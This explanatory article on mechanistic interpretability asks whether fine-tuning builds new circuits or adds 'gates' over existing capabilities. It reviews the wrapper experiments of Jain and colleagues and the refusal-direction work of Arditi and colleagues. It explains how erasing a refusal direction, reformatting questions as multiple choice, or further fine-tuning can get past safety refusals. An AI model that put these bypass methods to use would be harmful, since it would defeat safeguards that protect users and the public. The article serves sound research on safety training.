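# Do the gates that fine-tuning adds to language models count as new circuits?

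## What is a circuit, and what would it mean for fine-tuning to add one?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers first pretrain the network to predict the next piece across a very large body of text, much of it from the web, which produces a base model. They then train the base model further so that it works as an assistant, answering most requests and declining some. This second phase is called fine-tuning, or post-training in many papers.

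Fine-tuning often changes a model's behavior without erasing its capabilities. A model that declines to explain something may still contain the computation that would produce the explanation. In such cases, fine-tuning seems to have added a gate, a small mechanism that determines, depending on the input, whether a capability shows in the output. Refusal of harmful requests is the best-studied example. Researchers who reverse-engineer neural networks describe how the networks work in terms of circuits, and they disagree about whether a gate is a new circuit or an old one at a new setting.

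### From base model to chat model

A base model continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. This can happen even when the model has the knowledge to answer, because pretraining didn't train it specifically to answer questions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first correction. People or other models write good responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in those responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, but on text chosen for the purpose. If the examples include polite refusals of dangerous requests, the model learns to produce such refusals.

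Preference optimization uses comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict which response people prefer, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Both methods keep the model near its starting point, RLHF usually through an explicit penalty and DPO through the form of its loss. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgments with automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model already produces at least occasionally, which is one reason to suspect that it mostly changes how often the model uses existing computations.

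Fine-tuning involves much less training than pretraining. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) write that the learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the weights, is usually one to three orders of magnitude below the pretraining average, and the dataset is far smaller. Most of the base model therefore probably survives. This doesn't establish what changed, since a small change to the right weights can reverse an output.

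### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the running vector the residual stream and described it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, but every layer reads from it and adds its result back in. For layer $\ell$, leaving out a normalization step,

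$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, and $\mathrm{Attn}$ and $\mathrm{MLP}$ are the two kinds of component in each layer. Because every step is an addition, the final vector is a sum of contributions, and a researcher can examine what each component contributed. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless some component cancels it.

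Attention heads, which make up the $\mathrm{Attn}$ part, are the only components of the architecture that move information between tokens. Each head computes how much weight the current token should give to each earlier one, then copies over a transformed version of the information at those tokens. The words that make a request dangerous can appear anywhere in a prompt, but the response begins after the last token, so attention heads have to carry the relevant information forward before it can affect the first word of the answer.

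The feed-forward layers, or MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), work on one position at a time. An MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get its contribution. Each intermediate number is the activation of a neuron. The nonlinearity lets a neuron stay near zero on most inputs and respond strongly on a few, as an input-dependent switch would need to.

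Many neurons stand for more than one thing. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in a vision model that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore often work with directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, or more generally lines in the space of activations. If $\phi$ is a direction, the projection $\phi^\top h$ measures how far the current state $h$ lies along it, and researchers can test whether the output depends on that direction by adding or subtracting a multiple of $\phi$.

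The idea that many properties of a text correspond to directions is a working hypothesis with good support and known exceptions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), points out that a direction that can push a model toward or away from refusing may not capture everything about how the model represents refusal. There may be other, undiscovered structures with the same influence.

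### Circuits

The term circuit comes from the same work on vision models. Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a subgraph of a network. Its nodes are neurons or directions, and its edges are the connections between them, with their original weights. One of their examples is a neuron that detects cars. Its incoming weights favor wheels in the lower part of the image region it covers and windows in the upper part, so a person can read the rule for recognizing a car from the weights. Such an interpretation can be proved wrong, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changing its weights will do.

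Work on language models has loosened the definition somewhat. For Barez and colleagues, the nodes may be whole attention heads or MLP layers as well as features, and the edges represent the flow of information. Their first example is the induction circuit, in which two heads together continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose the name "Ada Lovelace" has appeared once. A first head has added to the token "Lovelace" the information that "Ada" came before it. When "Ada" appears again, a second head uses that information to attend to "Lovelace" and raises the probability that it comes next. Neither head could do this alone, and Elhage and colleagues found that such heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers.

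Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's weights but adds no heads, neurons or possible connections between them. An added circuit therefore has to be a computation that existing components perform together only after fine-tuning. The 2020 definition includes the weights in the circuit, and fine-tuning slightly changes nearly all of them, so if the definition is taken literally, every fine-tuned circuit is new. A usable notion of "the same circuit" has to allow some change in the weights, but the definition doesn't specify how much.

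A circuit is also relative to a set of inputs. Researchers often choose a dataset that elicits some behavior, then look for a small set of components that is enough to reproduce it. The set they find may not be the smallest, and a different dataset might have led them to another. So when researchers say the base model lacks some circuit, they are describing how it behaved on the prompts they tried. This matters in practice because base models can respond quite differently to a prompt in chat format than to plain text.

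### Ablation, patching and probes

Studies in this area often use three experimental tools, and much of the disagreement about gates comes from drawing conclusions from one of them that it can't support.

Ablation means removing a component or direction, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average, and measuring which behaviors get worse. If a behavior gets worse, that shows the intact model depended on the component for those inputs. It doesn't show that the component performs the behavior, since removing it may disturb something more general or put the network into a state it never normally enters. A component may also matter even if removing it does no damage, because other components may take over. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite a measurement in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

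Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves an internal activation, and inserts it during a run on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda use the pair "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The prompts share their language and sentence form, so if a patch moves the answer from Rome toward Paris, the researcher has located something that deals with the landmark. Inserting an activation from a run that shows the behavior into one that doesn't tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore it. The reverse insertion tests whether the original activation was necessary. An activation can be necessary without being sufficient. If a behavior needs both A and B, corrupting A breaks the behavior, but restoring A alone doesn't bring it back. With care, researchers can also patch between models, for example by inserting an activation from a base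 model into its fine-tuned descendant. Each result holds only for the prompts tested and the kind of difference between the two runs.

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts some property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in a linearly decodable form, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention. Failure is even weaker evidence. *Excess Separability* (2026), which reviews the method's limits, concludes that a failed probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at that layer. A more powerful probe doesn't solve the problem, because it may learn to compute the property from other information in the activations.

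For these reasons, no single tool establishes a circuit. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the evidence becomes strong when several interventions agree: patching restores the behavior, ablation removes it, replacing the proposed circuit with a simpler one preserves it, and the same results hold on new examples. However, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) argued that scores for how well a circuit accounts for a behavior are sensitive to how the experimenter does the ablation.

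### Building, reweighting and the case in between

Two outcomes of fine-tuning would be easy to classify. In the first, training builds components and connections for a computation that the base model did not perform. For example, a model that could not add has a new circuit if it contains heads and neurons that add after training. The second is reweighting, where training changes how strongly the model uses an existing computation. A base model that answers a question in formal prose a third of the time and in slang otherwise might come to use formal prose nearly always, with the machinery for both styles unchanged.

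The output alone does not show which of these happened. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, list what a drop in some unwanted behavior could mean: training may have removed the mechanism, built a competing one, rotated the representation that supports it, steered the model away from the states in which it is active, or weakened its effect on the output. They put the distinction into a formula for the probability of a behavior $b$ on input $x$, which in simplified notation reads

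$$p(b \mid x) \approx \sigma\big(\beta^\top [\,U^\top \phi(x) + \tau\,]\big).$$

The vector $\phi(x)$ describes the model's internal state, and $U$ picks out the few dimensions of it associated with the behavior. The vector $\beta$ sets how strongly movement in those dimensions affects the outcome, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues call it rewriting if training changes $U$. They call it reweighting if $U$ stays the same while the typical states, the strength or the threshold change.

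They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to show more or less of two behaviors, repeating itself and agreeing with the user's stated opinion. On average, SFT rotated the relevant dimensions about 25 degrees from those of the base model, and DPO rotated them about 8 degrees. So the training method seems to matter, at least for these two behaviors in this model. But rotating a representation does not by itself create a new computation, and a gate could consist only of a threshold that training has moved. Their distinction between rewriting and reweighting therefore does not exactly match the distinction between new and old circuits.

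Gates are hard to classify because they seem to fit both extremes. Jain and colleagues write a fine-tuned behavior as $g \circ f$, where $f$ is a capability from pretraining that the model still computes, and $g$ is a small learned transformation of its output, which they call a wrapper. A gate is a wrapper that acts on only some inputs. We can picture a refusal gate as a switch $s(x)$ that lets the answer through when it is off and replaces it with a refusal when it is on.

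Very little of this has to be new. The capability to answer is old by assumption, and the wording of a refusal may be old too, since pretraining text includes many written refusals. The switch also needs some way to recognize a harmful request, but a model trained on web text can plausibly already tell a question about poisoning someone from one about cooking. Fine-tuning then only has to supply the routing, the connection from recognizing such a request to declining it. That connection makes a new circuit if we define circuits by their connections, but not if we define them by their features. If the base model already had a faint version of the connection, fine-tuning may only have strengthened it. Whether the switch and the behaviors it selects between together count as a new circuit therefore depends partly on experiments and partly on where one draws the circuit's boundary.

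The question matters because developers claim that fine-tuning has removed a behavior. A company may report that its model no longer gives out some dangerous piece of knowledge, citing its refusals of test prompts. If training dismantled the computation, a user would have to teach it to the model again. If training put a gate in front of it, an unusual prompt or a little further training may be enough to bring it back. A test that records only refusals doesn't show which of these happened. Jain and colleagues found that when fine-tuning appeared to have deleted a capability, further training restored it faster than a model without the capability could learn it. They warned that a customer could accidentally remove a safety wrapper while fine-tuning for an unrelated task. Their experiments used synthetic tasks and small story-writing models, so they don't show how fast a large commercial model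 would recover a capability, but the warning applies to any model whose safety training left the underlying capability in place.

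## What is a learned gating wrapper, and how was it first demonstrated?

The term wrapper comes from a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, who considered three explanations for why a pretrained capability disappears from a model's output after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning might have deleted the capability, or it might have made the model rely more on another capability that also fits the task. The third possibility is that the capability still runs, but a small added step, the wrapper, changes its result.

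These are hard to tell apart in a large language model because nobody has a full list of what the model can do or what data it was trained on. Most of the experiments therefore used very small models whose capabilities the researchers had chosen.

### What counts as a capability

Jain and colleagues split each input $x$ into two parts. The part $x_i$ identifies which capability the model should use, and $x_d$ is the data to use it on. In "count the a's in banana", the instruction to count a's is $x_i$ and "banana" is $x_d$. A capability $\mathcal{C}$ is then a function $f_{\mathcal{C}}$ from data to answers, which here returns 3. By their Definition 1, a model $M$ with $L$ layers possesses the capability if, for every input that calls for it, there is a layer $\ell \le L$ such that

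$$\mathrm{Read}_\ell(M(x)) = f_{\mathcal{C}}(x_d),$$

where $\mathrm{Read}_\ell$ is a linear map applied to the activations at that layer. The answer doesn't have to reach the output. If a linear map can read the number 3 from a middle layer, the model can count a's, even if it goes on to print 7.

The definition holds only for a stated range of inputs. For example, an 8-bit adder can add, but it gives wrong results for numbers that need more than 8 bits. The researchers acknowledge that the definition is also an idealization, since real capabilities aren't right every time. A more serious problem is that Definition 1 relies on a probe alone, so a model would count as having a capability even if no later component used it.

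Under Definition 2, a capability is relevant to a task if fine-tuning on a fairly small dataset is enough to turn $f_{\mathcal{C}}$ into a function $g \circ f_{\mathcal{C}}$ that is correct on every example in the dataset. The capability is strongly relevant if the new function is also correct on all the other inputs the task covers, and weakly relevant if it works only on the examples in the dataset. For instance, the ability to recognize sentiment is strongly relevant to continuing a film review in the same tone. The ability to spot negation words is weakly relevant, because such words often go with unfavorable reviews, but a reviewer who calls a film "not bad" probably liked it.

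Jain and colleagues call $g$ a wrapper when they can find specific components, usually in the second half of the network, that seem to implement it. If the old behavior returns when they remove those components or train the model to unlearn them, they say the capability has revived.

### Models that count letters

The first set of models came from Tracr, a library that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. The researchers wrote a program that counts the a's in a string, compiled it into a network of three blocks (each an attention layer with its MLP), and fine-tuned the network to count b's. Because they had compiled the network themselves, they knew its original mechanism exactly. The drawback was that this mechanism had not been learned through training, and the weights were so sparse that the researchers had to add a little random noise to make fine-tuning stable.

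For the second set, they trained networks of about three million parameters from scratch on strings generated by a formal grammar. Special tokens at the start of each string specified the task and the letter it applied to. Pretraining covered five kinds of task, including counting, and fine-tuning then covered only counting b's. The researchers varied how often the pretraining tasks applied to b. One model had b as its target letter 0.1% of the time, and after pretraining it counted b's correctly in 27% of cases. Another had b as its target 30% of the time and reached 99.9% accuracy. The second model therefore started fine-tuning with a strongly relevant capability, while the first was good only at counting a's, which doesn't help much with b's.

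To make counting a's useful anyway, the researchers planted a correlation in the fine-tuning data. Some or all of the strings had exactly one more b than a. A model could then get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one, so $f$ is the old counter and $g$ is "add one". The shortcut is easy to detect because it fails on strings without the planted correlation.

The models took the shortcut. When b had been rare in pretraining and every fine-tuning string had the planted relation, the grammar-trained model counted b's with 100% accuracy on strings with the relation and 0% on strings without it. It had been fine-tuned for 10,000 steps at a tenth of the average pretraining learning rate. The compiled model, at one of its lower learning rates, scored 94% and 2%. Its attention pattern was easy to read and showed that it was still attending to the a's.

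### Is the old counter still there?

Judging by its outputs, the grammar-trained model seemed to have lost most of its original ability. It had counted a's perfectly before fine-tuning, but afterwards it was right 17.5% of the time on strings without the planted relation. Jain and colleagues used three tests to find out whether the model still contained the counter.

The first was pruning, a form of ablation. They estimated how much removing each neuron would reduce the error on the old task, then set the highest-scoring neurons to zero. In models fine-tuned at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore the counting of a's, and it made the counting of b's worse. Although choosing neurons by their effect on the old task's error is a mild form of optimization, deleting fifteen neurons out of thousands could hardly build a counter, so most of the counter must have been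 there already. In the compiled model, removing a single weight raised accuracy on the old task by over 60%. The pruned model still gave a range of answers, so it had not just settled on one common number.

Next, they trained linear probes on the residual stream after each block. In most conditions, the probes could predict the number of a's from the fine-tuned model about as well as from the original. The probes did worse when a weakly relevant capability was combined with the higher of the two learning rates tested.

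A model that finds the number of b's by adding one to the number of a's still needs the number of a's, so one could object that fine-tuning was bound to preserve it. Jain and colleagues partly answer this objection with a harsher experiment, in which they trained models to give a wrong answer, the number of b's, whenever the prompt asked for a's. This training directly penalized the old behavior, but probes could still read the number of a's in most conditions.

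The third test, which the paper introduced, was reverse fine-tuning. The researchers took a model fine-tuned to count b's and trained it again to count a's. If only a thin layer of changes covers the old counter, a few small updates should be enough to expose it. They compared this model with a control that had learned to count b's in pretraining and then had to learn to count a's. The control already knew the format of the task and how to count one letter, so any advantage the first model had over it should come from what remained of the original counter.

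Models with a strongly relevant capability recovered the old task in 100 to 1,000 steps. Models with a weakly relevant capability took about 3,000, and the control took about 4,500. The gap between the last two isn't large, and alone it would be weak evidence that a whole counter had survived. However, the control reached perfect accuracy only at the larger learning rate, while the fine-tuned models also recovered at the smaller one. The models trained to give wrong answers recovered about as quickly as the others. Fast recovery can show that something useful survived, but it doesn't identify which components did. The pruning results are more informative about that.

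### Stories without twists

Because counting letters is very different from writing text, Jain and colleagues repeated the probing and reverse fine-tuning on models that write children's stories. These models had 91 million parameters and were trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each story came with an instruction listing features it should have, such as dialogue, a bad ending or a twist. The researchers then used fine-tuning to try to stop the models from writing twists.

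The researchers tried three kinds of fine-tuning data. The simplest was the original collection without the twist stories. In the "mix and match" version, they also relabeled stories with foreshadowing as twist stories. In the "randomized" version, they added the request for a twist to stories that had none, so that the model learned to ignore the request. They then trained each model only on twist stories and measured how quickly the twists returned. For comparison, they gave the same training to a model that had never seen a twist story in pretraining. The table gives the share of generated stories with a twist, for models fine-tuned at the higher of two learning rates.

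| Model | Before reverse fine-tuning | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists filtered out | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtered and randomized | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtered, mix and match | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The second row is the fairest comparison with the control, because both models started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the model that could once write twists did so in 56% of its stories, against 31% for the control. Filtering alone barely counts as a removal, since the filtered model still wrote twists in 44% of its stories before any retraining. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up in how often it wrote twists, but its prediction error on twist stories stayed higher than that of the fine-tuned models.

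These percentages are rough. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 model classified whether each story had a twist, with 92% accuracy on test stories, so some of the 12% at the start may be misclassification. Nearly all the figures are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests each is based on a small number of stories. The drop from 88% to 50% in the third row is probably noise.

The probe results were similar. Fine-tuning at the lower learning rate removed almost none of the information about whether a story contains a twist, and fine-tuning at the higher rate removed somewhat more. But these probes tested whether the model could recognize a twist in a finished story. Recognizing twists is necessary for writing them but not sufficient, as Jain and colleagues point out, so the evidence about writing comes from the speed of relearning.

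### When fine-tuning does more than add a wrapper

Whether fine-tuning preserved the old mechanism depended heavily on the learning rate. When the researchers fine-tuned the compiled counter at the highest rate they tried, it learned to count b's perfectly, but its original attention pattern broke down. Reverse fine-tuning at a small learning rate could no longer restore the old counter. At the next rate down, with no planted correlation, the model learned to attend to b's but kept attending to a's, so the new computation appeared alongside the old one.

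In another compiled model, fine-tuning found two solutions to the same task, depending on the learning rate. The original program sorted the letters of a string and returned the fifth largest. Fine-tuning asked for a letter of a different rank, which requires changing only the last step. At the lowest learning rate, training kept the sorting, changed which position the model read out, and reached 91% accuracy without any planted correlation. At the two middle rates, it damaged the sorting, and accuracy was 29% and 53%. At the highest rate, accuracy was 99%, but the sorting pattern was gone. The scores of 91% and 99% alone would give no reason to suspect that only the first model had reused the old program.

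The effect of relevance is less clear. In the main text, Jain and colleagues associate wrappers with weakly relevant capabilities and write that fine-tuning mostly amplifies strongly relevant ones. This fits the case where b was common in pretraining and the data had no planted correlation. After 10,000 steps at a tenth of the pretraining learning rate, that model could still count a's in 97.5% of cases. At ten times that rate, accuracy fell to 14.7%. But in the appendix they also report wrappers over strongly relevant capabilities. At the large rate, some of these models learned what the researchers call an inhibitor, a wrapper that prevents the model from using the old capability, and pruning partly reversed this effect. The inhibitor is closer to a refusal than "add one" is, because it blocks a result instead of converting it into another useful one.

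Neural network theory does not rule out that fine-tuning builds something new. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that, in a simplified two-layer network, fine-tuning can add a neuron for a feature that pretraining never covered while keeping the useful features that pretraining did cover. The number of examples this takes grows only in proportion to the input dimension, whereas learning the whole task from scratch takes more examples as the number of features grows. A model can therefore learn a capability quickly without already having it, if it has most of the parts and needs to add only one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions to distinguish fine-tuning that brings out a latent capability from fine-tuning that teaches a new one.

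In these small networks, fine-tuning at a low learning rate commonly hid a capability but left it intact. The frequency may differ in chat models, because they have billions of parameters and their capabilities overlap in ways that a letter counter's don't.

### From a fixed transformation to a gate

"Add one" is a fixed transformation because it treats every count the same way. If two strings both contain four a's, the model answers five for both. A gate can give different outputs for two inputs with the same $f(x)$, because it also depends on something else about the input. Refusal needs a gate because a model that refuses everything is safe but useless, and developers want one that withholds only some answers.

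Jain and colleagues found a simple gate in one of their additional experiments. Three tokens meant "count" in pretraining, but fine-tuning to count b's used only one of them. Afterwards, the model failed to count a's when the prompt contained that token. It still counted a's perfectly with either of the other two, as long as b had been common enough in pretraining. The change had unintentionally become tied to the fine-tuning token. Probes could read the number of a's around the middle layers even when the model answered wrongly.

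A small invented example shows how a gate could work in a chat model. Suppose the model has only two possible responses, to answer or to refuse. It gives each a score, called a logit, and the probability of answering depends on the difference between them:

$$P(\text{answer}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - r)}}.$$

The answer logit $a$ is 4 and the refusal logit $r$ starts at 1, so before fine-tuning the model answers with probability 0.95. Fine-tuning then adds a gate that reads a harm signal $h$ between 0 and 1:

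$$r(h) = 1 + 6\,\sigma\big(10(h - 0.5)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

For a harmless request with $h = 0.1$, the gate raises the refusal logit by only 0.11, to 1.11. The answer logit is 4, so the model still answers with probability 0.95. For a harmful request with $h = 0.9$, the answer logit is also 4, but the gate raises the refusal logit by 5.89, to 6.89, so the model refuses with probability 0.95. Without the gate, the model would answer the harmful request as readily as the harmless one.

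Unlike the gate, a fixed transformation that added 6 to the refusal logit for every input would make the model refuse both requests with probability 0.95. Real removal would lower the answer logit instead. If training had cut the answer logit for harmful requests from 4 to −1.89 and left the refusal logit at 1, the model would refuse them with exactly the same probability as the model with the gate, because only the difference between the logits affects the output.

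The example also shows how sensitive behavior can be to one setting. The model answers a borderline request with $h = 0.4$ 80% of the time when the threshold is 0.5, but only 20% of the time if training lowers the threshold to 0.3 and changes nothing else. A harmful request that produces a low harm signal also gets through, because the gate has no access to the request's content except through $h$.

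Detecting a gate in a real model requires comparing the effect of fine-tuning across prompts, because an average over many prompts can't distinguish a gate from a weak change that applies everywhere. *TuCo* (2025), which cites the wrapper result as background, proposes a measure of how much fine-tuning contributed to the response to each prompt.

### How safety training treats unsafe requests

The 2023 experiments had little to do with safety itself. In 2024, Jain, Lubana and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier experiments, asked whether safety training acts more on unsafe inputs than on safe ones (*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*).

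They again used grammar-generated strings and models of about three million parameters. Each input combined operators, which tell the model what to do, with operands, the material to do it on. For example, "design" is an operator and "bicycle" or "bomb" an operand. Whether a request is safe depends on the combination, since designing a bicycle and asking about the history of bombs are both harmless, but designing a bomb is not. Likewise, in the synthetic data, eight of the ten operators used in safety training made the input unsafe when paired with some operands, but only two did when paired with the others, so the model had to use both parts. Safety training taught it to follow safe instructions as before and to respond to unsafe ones with a fixed "null" output, which stood for a refusal. The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and an unlearning method that penalizes the unwanted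 output. With all three, accuracy was at least 98.6% on safe inputs and 99.6% on unsafe ones.

They then examined how the weights had changed. Let $W_{\mathrm{IT}}$ be the first matrix of an MLP after instruction training, $W_{\mathrm{ST}}$ the same matrix after safety training, and $\Delta W$ the difference. Any matrix breaks down into a sum of simple parts, each of which reads one direction $v_i$ and writes another direction $u_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. For an activation $\mathbf{a}$ that enters the layer, this gives

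$$W_{\mathrm{ST}}\,\mathbf{a} = W_{\mathrm{IT}}\,\mathbf{a} + \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i\,(v_i^\top \mathbf{a}).$$

The sum is what safety training added. If $\mathbf{a}$ has almost no component along the directions $v_i$, the sum is close to zero and the layer behaves much as it did before. Jain and colleagues found this for safe inputs in the last block of the network. For unsafe inputs the sum was clearly larger, mostly because of a few directions, and the contrast between safe and unsafe inputs was sharper with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning. So the update works as a gate. Its effect grows with $v_i^\top \mathbf{a}$ and has no built-in threshold, but the nonlinear function after the matrix can make the response more like a switch.

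The directions $u_i$, which the update writes to, lay mostly outside the range of outputs that the old matrix could produce. Much of this is expected, because the matrix turns 192 numbers into 768, so most possible output directions are outside its range anyway. But when a model received further ordinary instruction training instead, its update lay outside that range to a smaller degree. Safety training therefore seems to write into directions that the layer had made little use of, and this may be why safe and unsafe inputs end up in separate clusters of activations in the later layers. A single direction accounted for about 62% of the unsafe cluster's total spread, against 12% for the safe cluster. Research on refusal in full-sized chat models has found a direction with a similar role.

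These are correlations, but the researchers also intervened on the weights. They replaced the old weights with $W_{\mathrm{IT}} + \alpha\,\Delta W$ and varied $\alpha$ from 0, which gives the model before safety training, to 1.5, which exaggerates the change. As $\alpha$ increased, the unsafe inputs moved further from the safe ones and the model's behavior on them changed, while its behavior on safe inputs stayed much the same. With supervised fine-tuning, values above 1 made the model more robust with little loss of performance on safe inputs. However, the gate depended on detecting unsafe inputs. Inputs that disguised an unsafe request produced activations similar to those of safe ones, and the update hardly affected them.

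Jain and colleagues also looked at Meta's Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using 500 safe and 500 unsafe prompts. In the chat versions, the two kinds of prompt formed separate clusters, and in Llama-2 the activations for unsafe prompts had changed more than those for safe ones. But Meta had not released a version of Llama-2 with instruction training and no safety training, so they compared the base model with the finished chat model. That difference includes everything the model learned about being an assistant, so it can't isolate a safety gate as the synthetic experiment did. The measurements also concern where the update acts and don't test whether a model that refuses has still worked out the answer, which is the part of the wrapper hypothesis that the counting experiments supported.

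## What shows that a refusing model still has the capability it withholds?

To test whether a refusing model still has knowledge of a subject, researchers can disable refusal inside the model without adding any knowledge, then examine what it writes. The refusal alone is not enough evidence, because a model without that knowledge can refuse in the same way.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, measured the difference that a harmful request makes to a chat model's internal state. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, recorded the residual stream, and averaged the activations for each kind of request. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

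$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

This vector differs by layer and token position, so Arditi and colleagues computed it at every layer for the last few tokens of the prompt, which are the chat-template tokens between the request and the response. As $r$, they chose the version that changed refusal most effectively on a small validation set while disturbing other behavior least. They present their result as proof that such a direction exists and don't claim to have found the best way to extract it.

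They did this for 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In the main test, they erased only the part of the residual stream that lies along $r$ while each model responded to 100 new harmful requests. The models had refused nearly all of these requests before, but now they mostly complied. When the researchers instead added $r$ to the residual stream while the models responded to 100 harmless requests, the models began to refuse them. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous.

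Erasing $r$ tests whether the direction is necessary for refusal, and adding it tests whether it is sufficient. The erasure result is the one that bears on hidden capabilities, because erasing $r$ removes one dimension out of thousands and adds no information about any subject. The researchers computed $r$ from requests alone, without any harmful answers, so $r$ is unlikely to have carried the content of an answer into the model. If a model writes a competent answer once $r$ is gone, it must already have had the capability. The pruning of the letter-counting models relied on the same reasoning.

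In the previous section's invented example of a gate, erasing $r$ would bring the refusal logit for a harmful request back down to 1, while the answer logit would stay at 4, as it had all along. If training had instead damaged the ability to answer, erasing $r$ might still stop the model from refusing, but its answers would be vague or wrong. Showing that the capability is intact therefore requires checking that the answers are good, not only that the refusals stop.

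### How good are the answers?

Arditi and colleagues searched each response for typical refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", and also used Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful content, to classify it as safe or unsafe. The phrase search would count gibberish as compliance. Llama Guard 2 is a stricter test, but it measures harmfulness rather than correctness. One of the published examples is a defamatory article about a US president's supposed drug addiction, which takes fluency and invention to write but no specialist knowledge.

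The researchers also checked whether removing the refusal direction made the models worse at ordinary tasks. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the largest model of each family. MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, ARC contains school science questions, GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems, and TruthfulQA contains questions about popular misconceptions.

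| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

The first three columns show little more than noise, but TruthfulQA scores fell for every model. Arditi and colleagues point out that this benchmark includes conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which a chat model might normally be reluctant to discuss, so some loss makes sense. Part of the loss also seems to come from the crude way of computing $r$. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimization to search for directions that control refusal and have little effect on responses to harmless prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing the difference-in-means direction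 lowered the TruthfulQA score by 8.0 points, while erasing the optimized direction lowered it by 4.4. Across their models, optimization reduced the loss by 40% on average.

These benchmarks show that the intervention didn't severely impair the models. They can't show whether a model has the particular knowledge it withholds, because they test tasks such as arithmetic, which the models never refused to do.

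A more direct test is to ask about the same hazardous facts in a form that the model refuses and in a form that it doesn't. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues did this in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), using a public benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that evaluators use as a proxy for knowledge relevant to weapons. They made an open version of each question, without the answer options, gave it to Llama-3.1-8B ten times, and counted the refusals. The model almost never refused the multiple-choice versions. Its multiple-choice accuracy was about as high on questions whose open version it usually refused as on those whose open version it never refused, and in some subjects it was higher. Qwen3-8B, which refuses less in general, showed a similar pattern.

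The refusal direction helps explain the difference. On questions that Llama usually refused, the cosine similarity between its activations and the refusal direction was about 0.11 when the question was open-ended and 0.035 when it was multiple-choice. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Harmless requests scored about 0.03, so the multiple-choice version barely activated the gate. Erasing the refusal direction from the multiple-choice runs left the choice of letter almost unchanged, as one would expect if the direction controls whether the model answers but doesn't encode the answer. The geometric evidence from Qwen was much weaker.

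However, choosing one of four options is easier than writing a full answer, and random guessing is right a quarter of the time. Epifantsev and colleagues cite evidence that models can sometimes choose correctly without seeing the question. Their result makes it hard to argue that safety training deleted the facts, but it is weaker evidence that the model could combine those facts into a long, accurate explanation. The best test would be to compare full answers, question by question, with those of a model that had never learned to refuse, which neither Epifantsev and colleagues nor Arditi and colleagues did.

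### Recognizing harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues left open what their direction represents. They called it the refusal direction because of what it does, but acknowledged that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. Their method couldn't distinguish refusal from harm because the harmful requests in their data were also the ones the models refused. Separating the two requires harmful requests that a model accepts, or harmless ones that it refuses.

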